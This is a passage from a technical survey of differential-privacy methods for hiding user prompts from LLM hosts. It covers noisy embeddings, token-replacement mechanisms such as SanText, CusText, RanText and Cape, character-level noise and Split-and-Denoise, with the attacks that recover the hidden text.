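In high dimensions Z is close to normally distributed, so we can convert each threshold to a probability. At ε = 10, the threshold of 2.896 is 1.67 standard deviations, so the noisy embedding is closer to the original word than to its nearest neighbour about 95 percent of the time. The other threshold is only 0.16 standard deviations, so the noisy embedding is closer to the first neighbour than to the second about 56 percent of the time. Even against the 101st neighbour, where the threshold is 0.999, the first neighbour is closer only about 72 percent of the time.

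The next table repeats the calculation for other embeddings at ε = 10, using the average thresholds that Asghar and colleagues report.

| Embeddings | Threshold, original against nearest | Original wins | Threshold, nearest against second | Nearest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe-Wiki, 50 dimensions | 1.369 | 97% | 0.172 | 60% |
| GloVe-Wiki, 300 dimensions | 2.896 | 95% | 0.282 | 56% |
| fastText, 300 dimensions | 1.493 | 81% | 0.239 | 55% |
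| Word2Vec, 300 dimensions | 0.763 | 67% | 0.058 | 51% |

Word2Vec's distances are shorter, so noise at the same ε disturbs its words more. At ε = 50 its two figures are 99 and 57 percent. The gap between the columns appears even in 50 dimensions, and Asghar and colleagues conclude that higher dimensions make the problem only slightly worse.

The mechanism returns the original word only if that word is nearer to the noisy point than every other word in the vocabulary. Each distant word is unlikely to be nearer than the original, but there are far more distant words than close ones. Suppose that all 100 close neighbours of a GloVe-Wiki word are 5.8 units away and the other 399,900 words are all twice as far. At ε = 10, each close neighbour has about a 5 percent chance of ending up nearer to the noisy point than the original does, and each distant word has about 1 chance in 2,200. On average,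 about five close words and 180 distant ones end up nearer. These counts vary a lot, because one noise vector may put many words nearer than the original and the next may put none. But when the output does change, the new word probably comes from the distant group.

Asghar and colleagues compare this to adding noise to Americans' locations and reporting the nearest state. The noise usually moves a resident of Hawaii into the ocean, where the nearest state is still Hawaii, but the same noise moves someone in Kansas to another state. Nearly every word in these embeddings is isolated like Hawaii, although earlier work, including the stretched noise of Xu and colleagues, treated isolated words as exceptions.

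Location privacy protects isolated places by weighting each place by how many people are there, but this is hard to do for text. It would require dividing the embedding space into cells and counting the words in each one, and cutting each of 300 dimensions in two already gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells. Scaling the noise to the largest distance in the vocabulary would protect isolated words, but it brings back ordinary local differential privacy and the problem of every word turning into any other.

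### An earlier warning, and a search shortcut

*On a Utilitarian Approach to Privacy Preserving Text Generation* (2021) notes that the original word comes back whenever the noise is shorter than half the distance to the nearest neighbour, and that rare words suffer most. But at ε = 10, where the noise is about ten times longer than that, the noisy point is still usually closer to the original than to that neighbour. The paper proposes sometimes outputting the second-nearest word to the noisy point, with a tuning parameter that controls how often. The thresholds above suggest that this won't reliably produce a synonym, because when the noisy point lies nearest to the original, a synonym is little more likely than any other word to be second-nearest.

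In the original experiments, Feyisetan and colleagues reported close replacements for "encryption", such as "encrypted", which should be rare if the fault is this strong. Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024) offer a likely explanation in *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*. They repeated the experiment with two ways of finding the word nearest to the noisy point. An exact search compares the point with every word in the vocabulary, while an approximate search uses an index that is faster but sometimes misses the nearest word.

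Over 1,000 runs at ε = 19, the exact search returned "encryption" 995 times. The approximate search returned it 315 times, and its next most common results were "encrypted" and "cryptographic". Across 319,774 words, the exact search returned the original word more than 99 percent of the time on average at ε = 25 and above, while the approximate search returned it about 11 percent of the time at ε = 25. Only the approximate figures resemble the published ones. Feyisetan and colleagues describe an exact search, but a code repository from the same institution, which cites their paper, uses an approximate one.

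Approximate search is still post-processing, so it has the same formal guarantee as exact search, but the practical protection is very different. If the auditing test from the previous section also used approximate search, a client could infer little from its good scores at ε = 23 and 29 about a system with exact search, which would send nearly every word unchanged.

The guarantee allows this because, with an average nearest-neighbour distance of 5.8 and ε = 10, the host's odds between a word and its closest neighbour can shift by a factor of up to e⁵⁸, or about 10²⁵. Lowering that factor to e² would require an ε of about 0.35, but the noise vector would then be over 800 units long and the output word would be almost random.

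### The same fault without a noise vector

Asghar and colleagues attribute the problem to the nearest-neighbour search, but they also found it in SanText, a 2021 system that has no such search. SanText picks each replacement directly from the whole vocabulary, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance, and it almost never chose a close neighbour on either GloVe-Wiki or Word2Vec. The problem therefore seems to come from the spacing of the words, and any mechanism that relies on raw distance has to deal with the empty space around each one.

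SanText gives a word at distance d a weight of e^(−εd/2), as the truncated mechanism of Carvalho and colleagues does for nearby words. The original word is at distance 0, so its weight is 1. With the made-up distances from before, at ε = 2 the original word gets about 20 percent of the probability, the 100 close neighbours get 6 percent in total, and the distant words get 74 percent. At ε = 2.5 the shares are 78, 6 and 16 percent. With these distances, no value of ε gives the close neighbours more than about 7 percent in total.

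*Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models* (Harel, Gilboa and Pinter, 2025) notes that SanText can replace a word with any word in the vocabulary, so it has a non-negligible chance of picking a dissimilar one. That may make the answer worse with little benefit to privacy.

### Choosing by rank

One way to remove the gap around each word is to replace distance with neighbour rank. The nearest neighbour then has rank 1 and the second nearest has rank 2, however far away they are.

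The client can't choose a replacement by how it ranks in closeness to the original word, because metric differential privacy needs a true distance and rank is not symmetric. Apart from Alaska, California is the nearest state to Hawaii, but dozens of states are nearer to California than Hawaii is. Rank can also break the triangle inequality, which the proof for the Laplace mechanism depends on.

Asghar and colleagues therefore apply the ranks after the noise. The client runs the Laplace mechanism as usual and finds the nearest word x\* to the noisy point. It then ranks the vocabulary by distance from x\*, with x\* itself at rank 0, and outputs the word of rank i with probability proportional to

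$$e^{-c\,\varepsilon\, i},$$

where c is a constant. This step uses only x\* and the public embedding table and never looks at the original word, so it is post-processing and the guarantee still holds. Here ε has no privacy role. It only makes the extra randomness fade as the noise does, so that at very high ε the client outputs the original.

With the repair, close neighbours made up a substantial share of the output on both GloVe-Wiki (c = 0.04) and Word2Vec (c = 0.007). At ε = 19 and c = 0.04, the formula gives x\* a probability of about 53 percent, its nearest neighbour 25 percent, and the second nearest 12 percent. A word like "encryption", which the exact search returned 995 times in 1,000, would come back unchanged about half the time.

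However, someone has to find c by trial and error for each vocabulary. Asghar and colleagues tried different values and kept the one that gave the best mix of original, close and distant words. The client can do this once in advance, but a value that suits one embedding table may do nothing in another. In the companion paper, Carpentier and colleagues say that they use the repair, but their printed algorithm has no c, which is the same as setting it to 1. At ε = 35, the chance of moving even one rank away from x\* would then be below one in a quadrillion.

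Their samples are still useful because they used the token embeddings of two language models, which can handle rare names missing from a table of whole words. With the embeddings of BART, a summarisation model, at ε = 100, the mechanism kept the house number and street in a note about "Emily Carter" but changed her name to "Rachel" followed by a fragment of code. At ε = 35, the output was gibberish, with unprintable characters and strings such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". With Llama-3's embeddings, the mechanism changed 99.9 percent of tokens at settings up to ε = 250.

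Even with a good c, the repair does not help when the noise lands on an unrelated word, because the client then outputs one of *that* word's neighbours, which is just as unrelated. The repair does turn unchanged words into similar ones, but it doesn't hide them very well. A host that knows the method and receives "encrypted" has a few words to try, and can often use the rest of the prompt to identify the original.

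### What this means for a code prompt

Xu and colleagues found that at ε = 20, the Laplace mechanism returned the average word unchanged about 95% of the time. In a 60-word coding request, about 57 words would then reach the host as the developer wrote them, enough to reveal what the company is building. The other three would probably be replaced with unrelated words. If "duplicate" or "return" is one of the words replaced, the model may write the wrong function or fail to understand the request.

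More noise would hide more of the words but break more of the request. Nguyen and colleagues write that, with methods of this kind, preserving the function of the code often means weakening the protection so much that reconstruction attacks succeed.

Unrelated names can make a model worse at completing code, even when the program would run the same. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave four models from 2024 the start of a Python function to complete, without a description of the task. Consistently replacing the function and variable names with names from an unrelated piece of code lowered Pass@1 by 17 to 34 percent relative to the original names. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 62.2 to 40.9. Newer models may be less easily misled.

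The Laplace mechanism would do more harm than this test suggests, because it draws new noise for every occurrence of a word. A variable that appears four times could stay the same three times and become "evanston" once, leaving an undefined name in the program. The mechanism can also change keywords and operators, which Shen and colleagues left unchanged.

When Shen and colleagues replaced names with similar ones, which is roughly what choosing by rank aims for, Pass@1 fell by 4 to 16 percent. Neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` lowered it by only 2 to 6 percent for three of the four models and slightly raised it for the fourth. Shen and colleagues suggest that, unlike a placeholder, a similar name can bring in associations of its own. Replacing `first_repeat_claim` with a consistent, meaningless name may therefore do less harm to the generated code than using a near-synonym,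 although simple renaming comes with no differential privacy guarantee.

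## Drawing replacements from a limited list of similar tokens

Like the truncated mechanism of Carvalho and colleagues, several systems skip the noise vector and draw each replacement directly from a list of candidates, and they are more likely to choose tokens similar to the original. They also output ordinary text, so they work with closed models.

These systems all use the exponential mechanism. The client gives every candidate y a score u(x, y) for how well it would replace the token x, then draws one with probability

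$$\Pr[M(x)=y] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon\, u(x,y)/2\Delta}}{\sum_{y' \in C} e^{\varepsilon\, u(x,y')/2\Delta}}.$$

Here C is the candidate set, and Δ is the most that any candidate's score can change when x changes. As in the truncated mechanism, the factor of one half keeps the ratio for any two tokens within the limit, which is e^ε here, but only if both tokens have the same candidate set. Shrinking the set makes the replacements more similar to the original, but it also makes that condition less likely to hold.

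### SanText: the whole vocabulary

Yue, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization*, introduced SanText, the system from the previous section that can output any word in the vocabulary. Its score is the negative distance between embeddings:

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] = C_x\, e^{-\varepsilon\, d(x,y)/2},$$

where C_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no division by Δ, so the exponent grows with distance and SanText meets metric differential privacy, not the ordinary local kind. To convert, multiply ε by the largest distance in the vocabulary. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Cape*, put that distance at about 14.86 for the embeddings SanText uses, so a published ε of 3 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 45.

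The probabilities depend only on the vocabulary, so the client can compute them once and reuse them. Yue and colleagues sanitised a set of film reviews this way in about 2 minutes, compared with 117 minutes for the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 3, a classifier trained and tested on these sanitised reviews was 83.7 percent accurate, compared with 53.5 percent on reviews sanitised with the Laplace mechanism and 92.5 percent on the original text.

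Much of that accuracy probably comes from words that did not change. Wu and colleagues rated the overlap between original and sanitised reviews on a scale from 0 to 100. SanText scored 0.9 at ε = 1, 71 at ε = 3 and 99 at ε = 6. This fits the earlier finding that SanText rarely outputs a close neighbour.

Yue and colleagues also offer a variant, SanText+, that treats only the rarest 90 percent of the vocabulary as sensitive and leaves the more common words unchanged 70 percent of the time. They note that "breast cancer" would then count as non-sensitive in text written by breast cancer patients. Similarly, a codename that appears throughout a company's files would usually stay unchanged if the client measured word frequency in those files.

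### CusText: a closed group of twenty

Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, divide the vocabulary into separate groups of K tokens, usually 20. Their algorithm picks a token, puts it in a group with its K − 1 nearest neighbours, removes the whole group from the vocabulary, and repeats. A token can only turn into a member of its own group Y′:

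$$\Pr[M(x)=y] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon\, u(x,y)/2}}{\sum_{y' \in Y'} e^{\varepsilon\, u(x,y')/2}}, \qquad u(x,y) = -\frac{d(x,y)}{d_{\max}},$$

where d_max is the largest distance within the group. The scores lie between −1 and 0, so Δ = 1 and distance can never reduce a candidate's weight by more than a factor of e^(ε/2).

CusText meets ordinary ε-differential privacy, but only between tokens in the same group. If the host receives `sorted`, it knows that the original was one of the twenty tokens in that group. Chen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 65,713 words, which makes about 3,300 groups, and the output always reveals the right one, whatever the value of ε. If only one word in the group fits the sentence, the host can identify the original.

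Groups formed late in the process are also made from whatever tokens are left. Chen and colleagues found that "she" and "alice" were grouped with less related words than "car" and "happy" were, and were easier to identify.

An attacker can identify the original token by requesting the same text repeatedly, because the original is always the most likely output and eventually becomes the most frequent one. With the GloVe embeddings, identifying "car" with 95 percent confidence took about 1,220 copies at ε = 1, 90 at ε = 3, and 6 at ε = 8. With SanText at its own ε of 3, one copy was enough.

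Chen and colleagues rescaled SanText's ε to match the ordinary definition. At ε = 1 to 3, SanText's film review classifier then did no better than guessing, while CusText's reached about 70 percent accuracy. The comparison is biased in CusText's favour because its ε does not count what the group reveals about the original token.

CusText has a more basic problem with code. In these tests, it sent words outside the vocabulary unchanged unless they were numbers. `HERON_EXEMPT` isn't in any such vocabulary, so the host would receive it as written.

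### RanText: a list with a random radius

Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *InferDPT*, let the size of the list vary. Their mechanism, RanText, adds Laplace noise to each coordinate of the token's embedding and measures how far the point has moved. That distance r becomes a radius, and every token closer to the original than r is a candidate. The client then draws one with probability

$$\Pr[y \mid t] = \frac{e^{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(1 - d(t,y)/r\right)}}{\sum_{y' \in C_r(t)} e^{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(1 - d(t,y')/r\right)}},$$

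where C_r(t) is the list for the original token t. Any token can in principle be on the list, but a distant one only gets there when the radius happens to be large.

The table applies the formulas to `sort` from the earlier four-token example, at ε = 2. It assumes that CusText uses groups of two and that RanText has drawn a radius of 2.5.

| Replacement for `sort` | SanText | CusText | RanText |
|---|---|---|---|
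| `sort` | 67% | 73% | 48% |
| `sorted` | 25% | 27% | 32% |
| `filter` | 7% | 0 | 20% |
| `delete` | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Tong and colleagues prove ordinary ε-local differential privacy for drawing a replacement once the list is fixed. But the client builds the list around the token it is hiding, so a different token would have had a different list. Wu and colleagues estimate that creating the list adds about 9 to the privacy budget, for a total of about ε + 9.

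Even that sum is better read as an estimate than a bound. Adding the two budgets is valid only if the second step is private for every possible result of the first. With a radius of 2.5, `delete` can never replace `sort` but can replace itself, so seeing `delete` would rule out `sort` as the original token. Only the random choice of radius hides this, and the proof for a fixed list does not measure how well.

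The noise setting also jumps at ε = 2. It equals ε below that point and stays a little above 9 from there on, so raising ε from 1.9 to 2.1 shrinks the noise almost fivefold.

RanText deletes unknown words, so it does not leak them as CusText does. Tong and colleagues kept 11,000 English tokens from GPT-4's vocabulary and dropped everything else. This protects rare names, but a program with missing names is hard to complete, and it would also lose its brackets and indentation if those don't count as English tokens.

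### Cape: context and buckets

Wu and colleagues built Cape to address two weaknesses of choosing by distance. One is that embeddings can place opposites close together, such as "enjoyable" and "unenjoyable". Cape therefore runs a small language model on the client's machine to judge how well each candidate fits the surrounding text. The score for replacing token t with candidate y is

$$u(t,y) = L_y^{\,0.5}\cdot e^{-\bar d(t,y)},$$

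where L_y is the local model's score for y in that position, capped at a fixed limit, and d̄ is the embedding distance rescaled to between 0 and 1. (The exponent 0.5 is their default.)

Context would help less with the changes that matter most in a coding request. For example, "last" fits as well as "first" in "returns the first policy number to appear twice".

The other weakness is the size of the vocabulary. As in randomised response, the many poor candidates are together more likely to be chosen than the few good ones. With 50,000 tokens and ε = 6, the ten best candidates are together at most 0.08 times as likely to be chosen as all the others combined.

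Cape sorts the candidates into 50 buckets covering equal ranges of score. It picks a bucket with the exponential mechanism, using the bucket's average score, and then picks a token from it at random:

$$\Pr[M(t)=y] \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}\,\mathrm{mean}(b)}}{|b|} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in bucket } b.$$

Thousands of poor candidates in one bucket now share a single bucket's probability. But a token's chance of being drawn also depends on how many tokens are in its bucket, which varies with the original token. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee of ε + ε′, where ε′ is the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest bucket sizes. In their tests ε′ was about 8, so the largest bucket held around 3,000 times as many tokens as the smallest.

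The proof compares two possible tokens at one position. In Cape, however, the score at each position also depends on the original words around it, so the replacements for neighbouring words reveal some information about a hidden word. The total leakage about one token can therefore exceed ε + ε′.

Cape also leaves punctuation and 179 common English words unchanged. That happens to preserve `if`, `for`, `while` and `not`, but `def`, `return` and `else` are not on the list.

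| System | Possible replacements | What the published ε covers | Ordinary ε when the published ε is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanText | Any word | Metric privacy, per unit of distance | About 89 |
| CusText | A fixed group of 20 | Ordinary privacy within the group | No overall value |
| RanText | Tokens within a random radius | Ordinary privacy for a given list | About 15 |
| Cape | Any token, in 50 buckets | The choice of bucket | About 14 |

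The last column uses Wu and colleagues' conversions. They consider CusText's real privacy budget hard to quantify, and no finite ε holds between tokens in different groups. At an ordinary ε of 14, the host's odds of one token over another can shift by a factor of 1.2 million, so none of these settings gives strong formal protection. At roughly that ε, the overlap with the original text was 47 out of 100 for Cape, 16 for RanText and 1 for SanText. Some of Cape's lead comes from the words it never changes.

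### Rewriting the answer on the client's machine

Because the host answers the distorted prompt, Tong and colleagues' larger framework, InferDPT, adds a step to correct the answer. The client gives the original text and the host's answer to a small language model running locally. It instructs the model to continue the original text, using the host's answer as its main material and keeping the parts that fit.

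In one example, the text is about a man who has waited 19 years for a visa. The client sends "She being staying 28 day with an status in caught in a despite", and GPT-4 continues with a passage about a woman who hopes for a new life in the United States. The local model makes the passage about the man again, but keeps the prolonged uncertainty and the idea of a new life that remains out of reach.

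This works because GPT-4's answers to the original and distorted passages have words in common. Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to continue a passage 100 times and collected the words it used. As ε rose, more of those words also appeared in GPT-4's continuation of the distorted passage. The rewriting causes no further privacy loss as long as the result stays with the client. Rewriting added about 3.6 seconds per 100 tokens, slightly more than GPT-4 took to answer.

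### How good the rewritten text was

Tong and colleagues gave the system the first 50 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and had it write the next 100. GPT-4 was the host, and the local model was Vicuna-7B, compressed to 3.89 GB. The table gives scores at ε = 3 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human-written text (higher is better).

| Text | GPT-4, original prompt | Local model alone | With SanText+ | With CusText+ | With RanText |
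|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.671 | 0.197 | 0.407 | 0.581 | 0.587 |
| Wikipedia | 0.453 | 0.158 | 0.255 | 0.321 | 0.274 |
| Scientific papers | 0.736 | 0.366 | 0.230 | 0.455 | 0.395 |

Tong and colleagues describe the quality as comparable to GPT-4's. That is fair for the news result, but on scientific papers RanText barely improved on the local model alone, and at ε = 1 it scored slightly worse (0.359). They suggest that RanText falls behind CusText+ on these papers because it deletes proper nouns, which are more common there.

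They also measured coherence, the similarity between the original passage and its continuation. RanText scored 0.736 on news and GPT-4 scored 0.632, but this is weak evidence of how useful the host was, because the local model sees the original passage and can score well by staying close to it.

In a privacy test, an attacker listed the ten tokens closest to each one it received. At ε = 6, the original token was missing from the list more than 90 percent of the time with RanText. The reported comparison implies about 57 percent for SanText+ and 21 percent for CusText+. When asked to reconstruct the text, GPT-4 recovered more tokens than a smaller model did, but RanText still gave the best protection.

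This protection comes largely from sending words that are unlike the originals. At ε = 6, only 5 percent of RanText's replacements were synonyms of the original word, compared with 70 percent for CusText+.

Wu and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with a smaller local model, Qwen2-1.5B. They measured alignment, the similarity between the final text and the answer to the unprotected prompt. The unprotected system scored 65.1. The last column shows how often the ten-token attack failed against Cape, measured on film reviews rather than the Wikipedia text.

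| ε | InferDPT with RanText | CusText | Cape | Attack failed against Cape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 57.7 | 47.9 | 94% |
| 6 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 51.3 | 81% |
| 14 | 54.4 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 41% |
| 20 | 60.3 | 64.0 | 62.3 | 9% |

Cape scored higher than RanText at every setting, but it came close to the unprotected score only when the attack recovered nine in ten tokens. CusText scored well throughout, but even at ε = 1 the attack recovered about 60 percent of the sensitive tokens in the Wikipedia text.

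### Could the rewriting step work for code?

InferDPT sends the writing instruction unchanged and distorts only the document. That suits a harmless instruction such as "continue this text", but in the insurance prompt the instruction itself is sensitive. A client could send a generic instruction such as "complete this function" and distort the code, but then the description of the task would be distorted too.

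The step also relies on many answers being acceptable. A continuation about the wrong person still contains usable sentences, and the local model can change the pronouns, but a program for the wrong task may contain very little usable code. If "first" became "last" in the prompt, the host would return a correct function for finding the last repeated number. The local model would have to detect the difference and change the logic, and a model that can do this for a ten-line function could probably have written the function itself.

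The idea looks more promising when the distortion affects only names, because the host's program would then have the right structure and the local model would only have to put the real names back. But none of these four systems separates names from logic.

Code has an advantage over prose because the client can run tests on it. The client could ask the host for several programs, have the local model repair each one, and keep one that passes. But if each request used a newly distorted prompt, the privacy losses would add up, as in the attack on CusText. Asking for several answers to the same distorted prompt would avoid that, but they might all solve the same wrong problem.

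A fair test would compare the whole system with the local model working alone, as Tong and colleagues did for prose. Of the texts in their main tests, scientific papers are the closest to code, and the host's model improved the results least on them.

### Changing characters instead of words

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* needs no embeddings, candidate lists or local model. The client applies randomised response to each character, choosing from the 94 printable characters other than the space. A character stays the same with probability

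$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{93 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise becomes one of the other 93 at random. This is ordinary ε-local differential privacy for each character, and a word of m characters gets mε. At ε = 5.5, a character survives about 72 percent of the time, and a six-letter word has a total budget of 33. The spaces stay, so the host can see how long each word is.

The host does the repair itself. The client asks it to correct the errors and then carry out the task. On clinical notes, GPT-4o mini restored these shares of the words:

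| ε | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 5.0 | 43% | 6% |
| 5.5 | 70% | 18% |
| 6.0 | 83% | 34% |
| 7.0 | 92% | 74% |

The useful range is narrow. At ε = 5.5, asking the model to try a second time raised recovery of sensitive words only from 17.9 to 19.3 percent.

The same work compares this method with a word-level baseline, the Laplace mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues. For both, the host repaired the text and wrote a summary. The researchers measured how many sensitive terms stayed hidden and how similar the summary was to a summary of the original text. They did not match the methods by ε, because the same ε means different things for characters and words.

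On both clinical notes and emails, the character-level method generally gave better summaries than the baseline at a similar level of protection, probably because a misspelt word still carries clues to the original, while a replaced word may carry none. But the baseline has the faults described in the previous section, so this result does not show that the method would beat Cape or RanText.

Summaries also tolerate errors that programs don't. At ε = 5.5, the name `first_repeat_claim` has about a 0.3 percent chance of arriving intact, and operators such as `==` change as easily as letters. The host can probably restore much of the original text, but the more it restores, the less the method hides. In the clinical notes, the models restored hospital names more often than street addresses, which suggests that names built from common words are easier to recover. `HERON_EXEMPT` consists of two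 English words, so it may be easier to recover than a random string.

Repetition makes this worse. If a name occurs ten times in a file, about seven copies will have the right character at any given position, and the wrong characters will rarely match. Taking the most common character at each position would recover the name almost every time.

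## Sending noisy embeddings and removing the noise from the answer

Most hosts accept only text, so the systems described so far send ordinary words or characters. If a host accepts vectors, the client can skip the last step of the Laplace mechanism and send the noisy embeddings themselves. The privacy guarantee stays the same because it already covers the noisy vector. A noisy vector also carries more information than the word nearest to it, which might help the host's model. The difficulty is that the model was trained only on clean embeddings.

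### Noisy vectors compared with replaced words

Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, tested both options on BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text but does not write it. The client looked up the 768-dimensional embedding of each token and added Laplace noise. It then either sent the noisy vectors or replaced each one with the nearest token and sent the resulting text. The host fine-tuned BERT on whichever version it received. (Several papers on this approach call the noise parameter η, but it plays the same role as ε.)

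One task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. BERT reached 92.9 percent accuracy on the original sentences, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The last column of the table shows how often the token nearest to a noisy vector was the original one.

| ε | Noisy vectors | Replaced words | Noisy vectors, BERT trained on noise | Tokens the host can recover |
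|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 60.9% | 11% |
| 100 | 53.0% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 34% |
| 125 | 56.1% | 83.6% | 78.1% | 64% |
| 150 | 56.7% | 89.7% | 84.0% | 85% |
| 175 | 59.8% | 91.5% | 86.9% | 95% |

With ordinary BERT, replaced words did far better than noisy vectors, because rounding a noisy vector to the nearest token often restores the original. At ε = 175 the noise averages 4.4 units in length, more than twice the typical distance between two tokens, yet the nearest token is still usually the original, as with GloVe. The good scores at high ε therefore come mostly from text that barely changed. Sending the noisy vectors instead hides no more, since the host can round them itself.

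When words changed, the replacements varied widely. At ε = 100, "emotions" was unchanged in 14 percent of 1,000 draws. The draws produced 825 different words, so nearly all the replacements appeared only once.

The noisy vectors did worse on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT scored exactly 63.18 percent at ε = 75, 100 and 125, which suggests that it gave the more common answer every time. Adding the noise later, to BERT's summary of the whole sentence, lowered the score by 30 percentage points even at ε = 175.

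### Training the host's model on noise

The fourth column of the table shows results from a version of BERT that Qu and colleagues trained further on public books and Wikipedia, with the same kind of noise added. BERT learns by predicting hidden tokens. The training that worked best for vectors had it predict the original token from a noisy context.

This training improved results on vectors much more than on replaced words, and under heavy noise the vectors gave better results. On the question pairs at ε = 75, BERT with this training reached 71.2 percent on vectors and 66.9 percent on replaced words. At ε = 125 and above, replaced words again gave better results on both tasks.

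The host had to keep the embedding table fixed during this training. When Qu and colleagues let the table change, the noise became less likely to move an embedding from one token to another. This improved accuracy but weakened the protection at the same ε.

The host can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a short series of vectors that it puts in front of every input. This method, called prompt tuning, takes less compute. Li, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services*, found that it works badly on text that the client has distorted. Their system, RAPT, adds a second training task.

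The client puts a fixed string of random words, such as "erect langley bain jazz", in front of each training example and distorts the combined text by replacing words. The host's model then learns to do the client's task and to reconstruct the random words from their distorted versions. The client can safely reveal those words because they mean nothing. After training, the host discards the part of the model that reconstructs them.

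RAPT also replaces only nouns, verbs, pronouns and prepositions, each with a word of the same part of speech. Without that restriction, "I would like to eat a burger" became "It rogate calhoun to drive 25 pulitzer". Like the part-of-speech filter of Arnold and colleagues, the restriction reveals each word's part of speech and leaves other words unchanged.

Both approaches need training data for a particular task, so they suit a company sorting thousands of similar messages better than a developer whose next request may be for any kind of program.

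### Split-and-Denoise

*Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023) leaves the host's model unchanged and corrects its output on the client's machine. It uses split inference, in which the client runs the first part of a model, here only the embedding table, and the host runs the rest. The host returns a single vector that summarises the whole text, and the client uses it for its own task, such as classification.

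The steps are as follows:

1. The client looks up the embedding of each token.
2. It adds multidimensional Laplace noise.
3. If a noisy vector is longer than the longest embedding in the table, the client shortens it to that length. This is post-processing, so the guarantee holds. The client also records the difference between each vector it sends and the original embedding.
4. The host runs the noisy vectors through the rest of the model and returns the summary vector.
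5. The client feeds the summary vector, the noisy embeddings and the recorded noise into a small local model, the denoiser, which estimates what the summary would have been without noise.

The client does the correction because it knows exactly what noise it added. Mai and colleagues argue that a host able to remove the noise could probably reconstruct the text too. They prove a minimum error for any unbiased denoiser on the host's side, but the minimum is proportional to 1/(e^(εB) − 1), where B is the largest distance between two embeddings. At ε = 100 and B = 1 that is practically zero, so the bound is of little use for many of their settings. Their experiment is better evidence, because a denoiser given only the noisy vectors did worse than the client's in almost every case, usually by more than 10 percent.

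The host trains the denoiser in advance on public text. It runs each text through the model with and without noise, then trains the denoiser to recover the clean summary from the noisy one by minimising the squared error. Mai and colleagues used about 100,000 examples from 20 datasets, including news, tweets, product reviews and Wikipedia. They trained three denoisers for different ranges of ε, and the client downloads the one it needs. The denoisers are transformers with three to six layers, and each took 3 to 30 hours to train on a single GPU.

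They tested versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on four tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, spotting paraphrases in two datasets, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The client trained a small classifier on the denoised vectors. Compared with no noise, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 percent for BERT, 4.5 percent for T5 and 5.3 percent for GPT-2. ε ranged from 0.001 for T5 to 500 for BERT because the models' embeddings have very different scales.

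Another measure, AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, makes the results look weaker.

| Model and task | ε | Noisy vectors alone | Replaced words | RAPT | Split-and-Denoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, question pairs | 100 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.528 | 0.675 |
| GPT-2 Large, news paraphrases | 100 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.556 |
| T5 Large, does one sentence follow | 0.1 | 0.537 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.599 |

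Split-and-Denoise beats the alternatives here, but only BERT moves far from guessing.

It is also unclear how much the host contributes. At ε = 0.01, BERT Base still scored 0.650 on the question pairs, even though the noise averages 76,800 units before shortening and the host receives almost pure noise. The denoiser has both the noisy embeddings and the noise, and subtracting the noise gives the original text's embeddings. It may therefore be solving much of the task without the host's help. Running the denoiser without the host's vector would settle the question, but the reported ablations only move the denoiser to the host or remove the shortening step.

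Mai and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour search recovered under 1 percent of BERT's tokens at any ε up to 500, which is hard to reconcile with the 34 percent that Qu and colleagues recovered at ε = 100. Shortening the vectors may explain part of the gap, because it can mislead a search by distance. But a host could largely undo the shortening. At ε = 100 the noise has an average length of 7.7 with a standard deviation of only 0.3, so the host knows roughly how long each vector was. The 34 percent figure is therefore safer for planning.

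For a 128-token text on BERT Base, the approach took 0.03 seconds of computation, compared with 420 seconds for one of the encryption-based methods. With the largest GPT-2, it saved the client about 95 percent of the computation needed to run the whole model locally.

Mai and colleagues acknowledge that text generation is harder because early errors compound as the model writes. They suspect that a single general-purpose denoiser could not correct these errors. They also tried larger models, including LLaMA and OPT-6.7B. The vectors came out closer to the clean ones, but accuracy still needed improvement. Researchers have since tested Split-and-Denoise on code generation, which combines both problems.

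### Would running more layers on the client help?

A client with a good computer could run several layers instead of just the embedding table, so the host would receive vectors that already mix information from the whole prompt. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) tested how well this hides the text when the client runs the model's first five blocks and the host knows their weights. Assuming the host knows the weights is reasonable when the model is public. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), one version of the attacker uses a downloaded copy of the client's layers.

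The host starts with a random embedding for each position in the prompt and runs them through its copy of the client's blocks. It compares the result with what the client sent, then adjusts all the embeddings to bring the two closer. After 2,000 rounds, it replaces each embedding with the nearest token.

Without noise, this attack recovered between 92 and nearly 100 percent of the prompt's tokens across ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families. The prompts were general questions and messages between patients and doctors. Recovering a 100-token prompt took about 40 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

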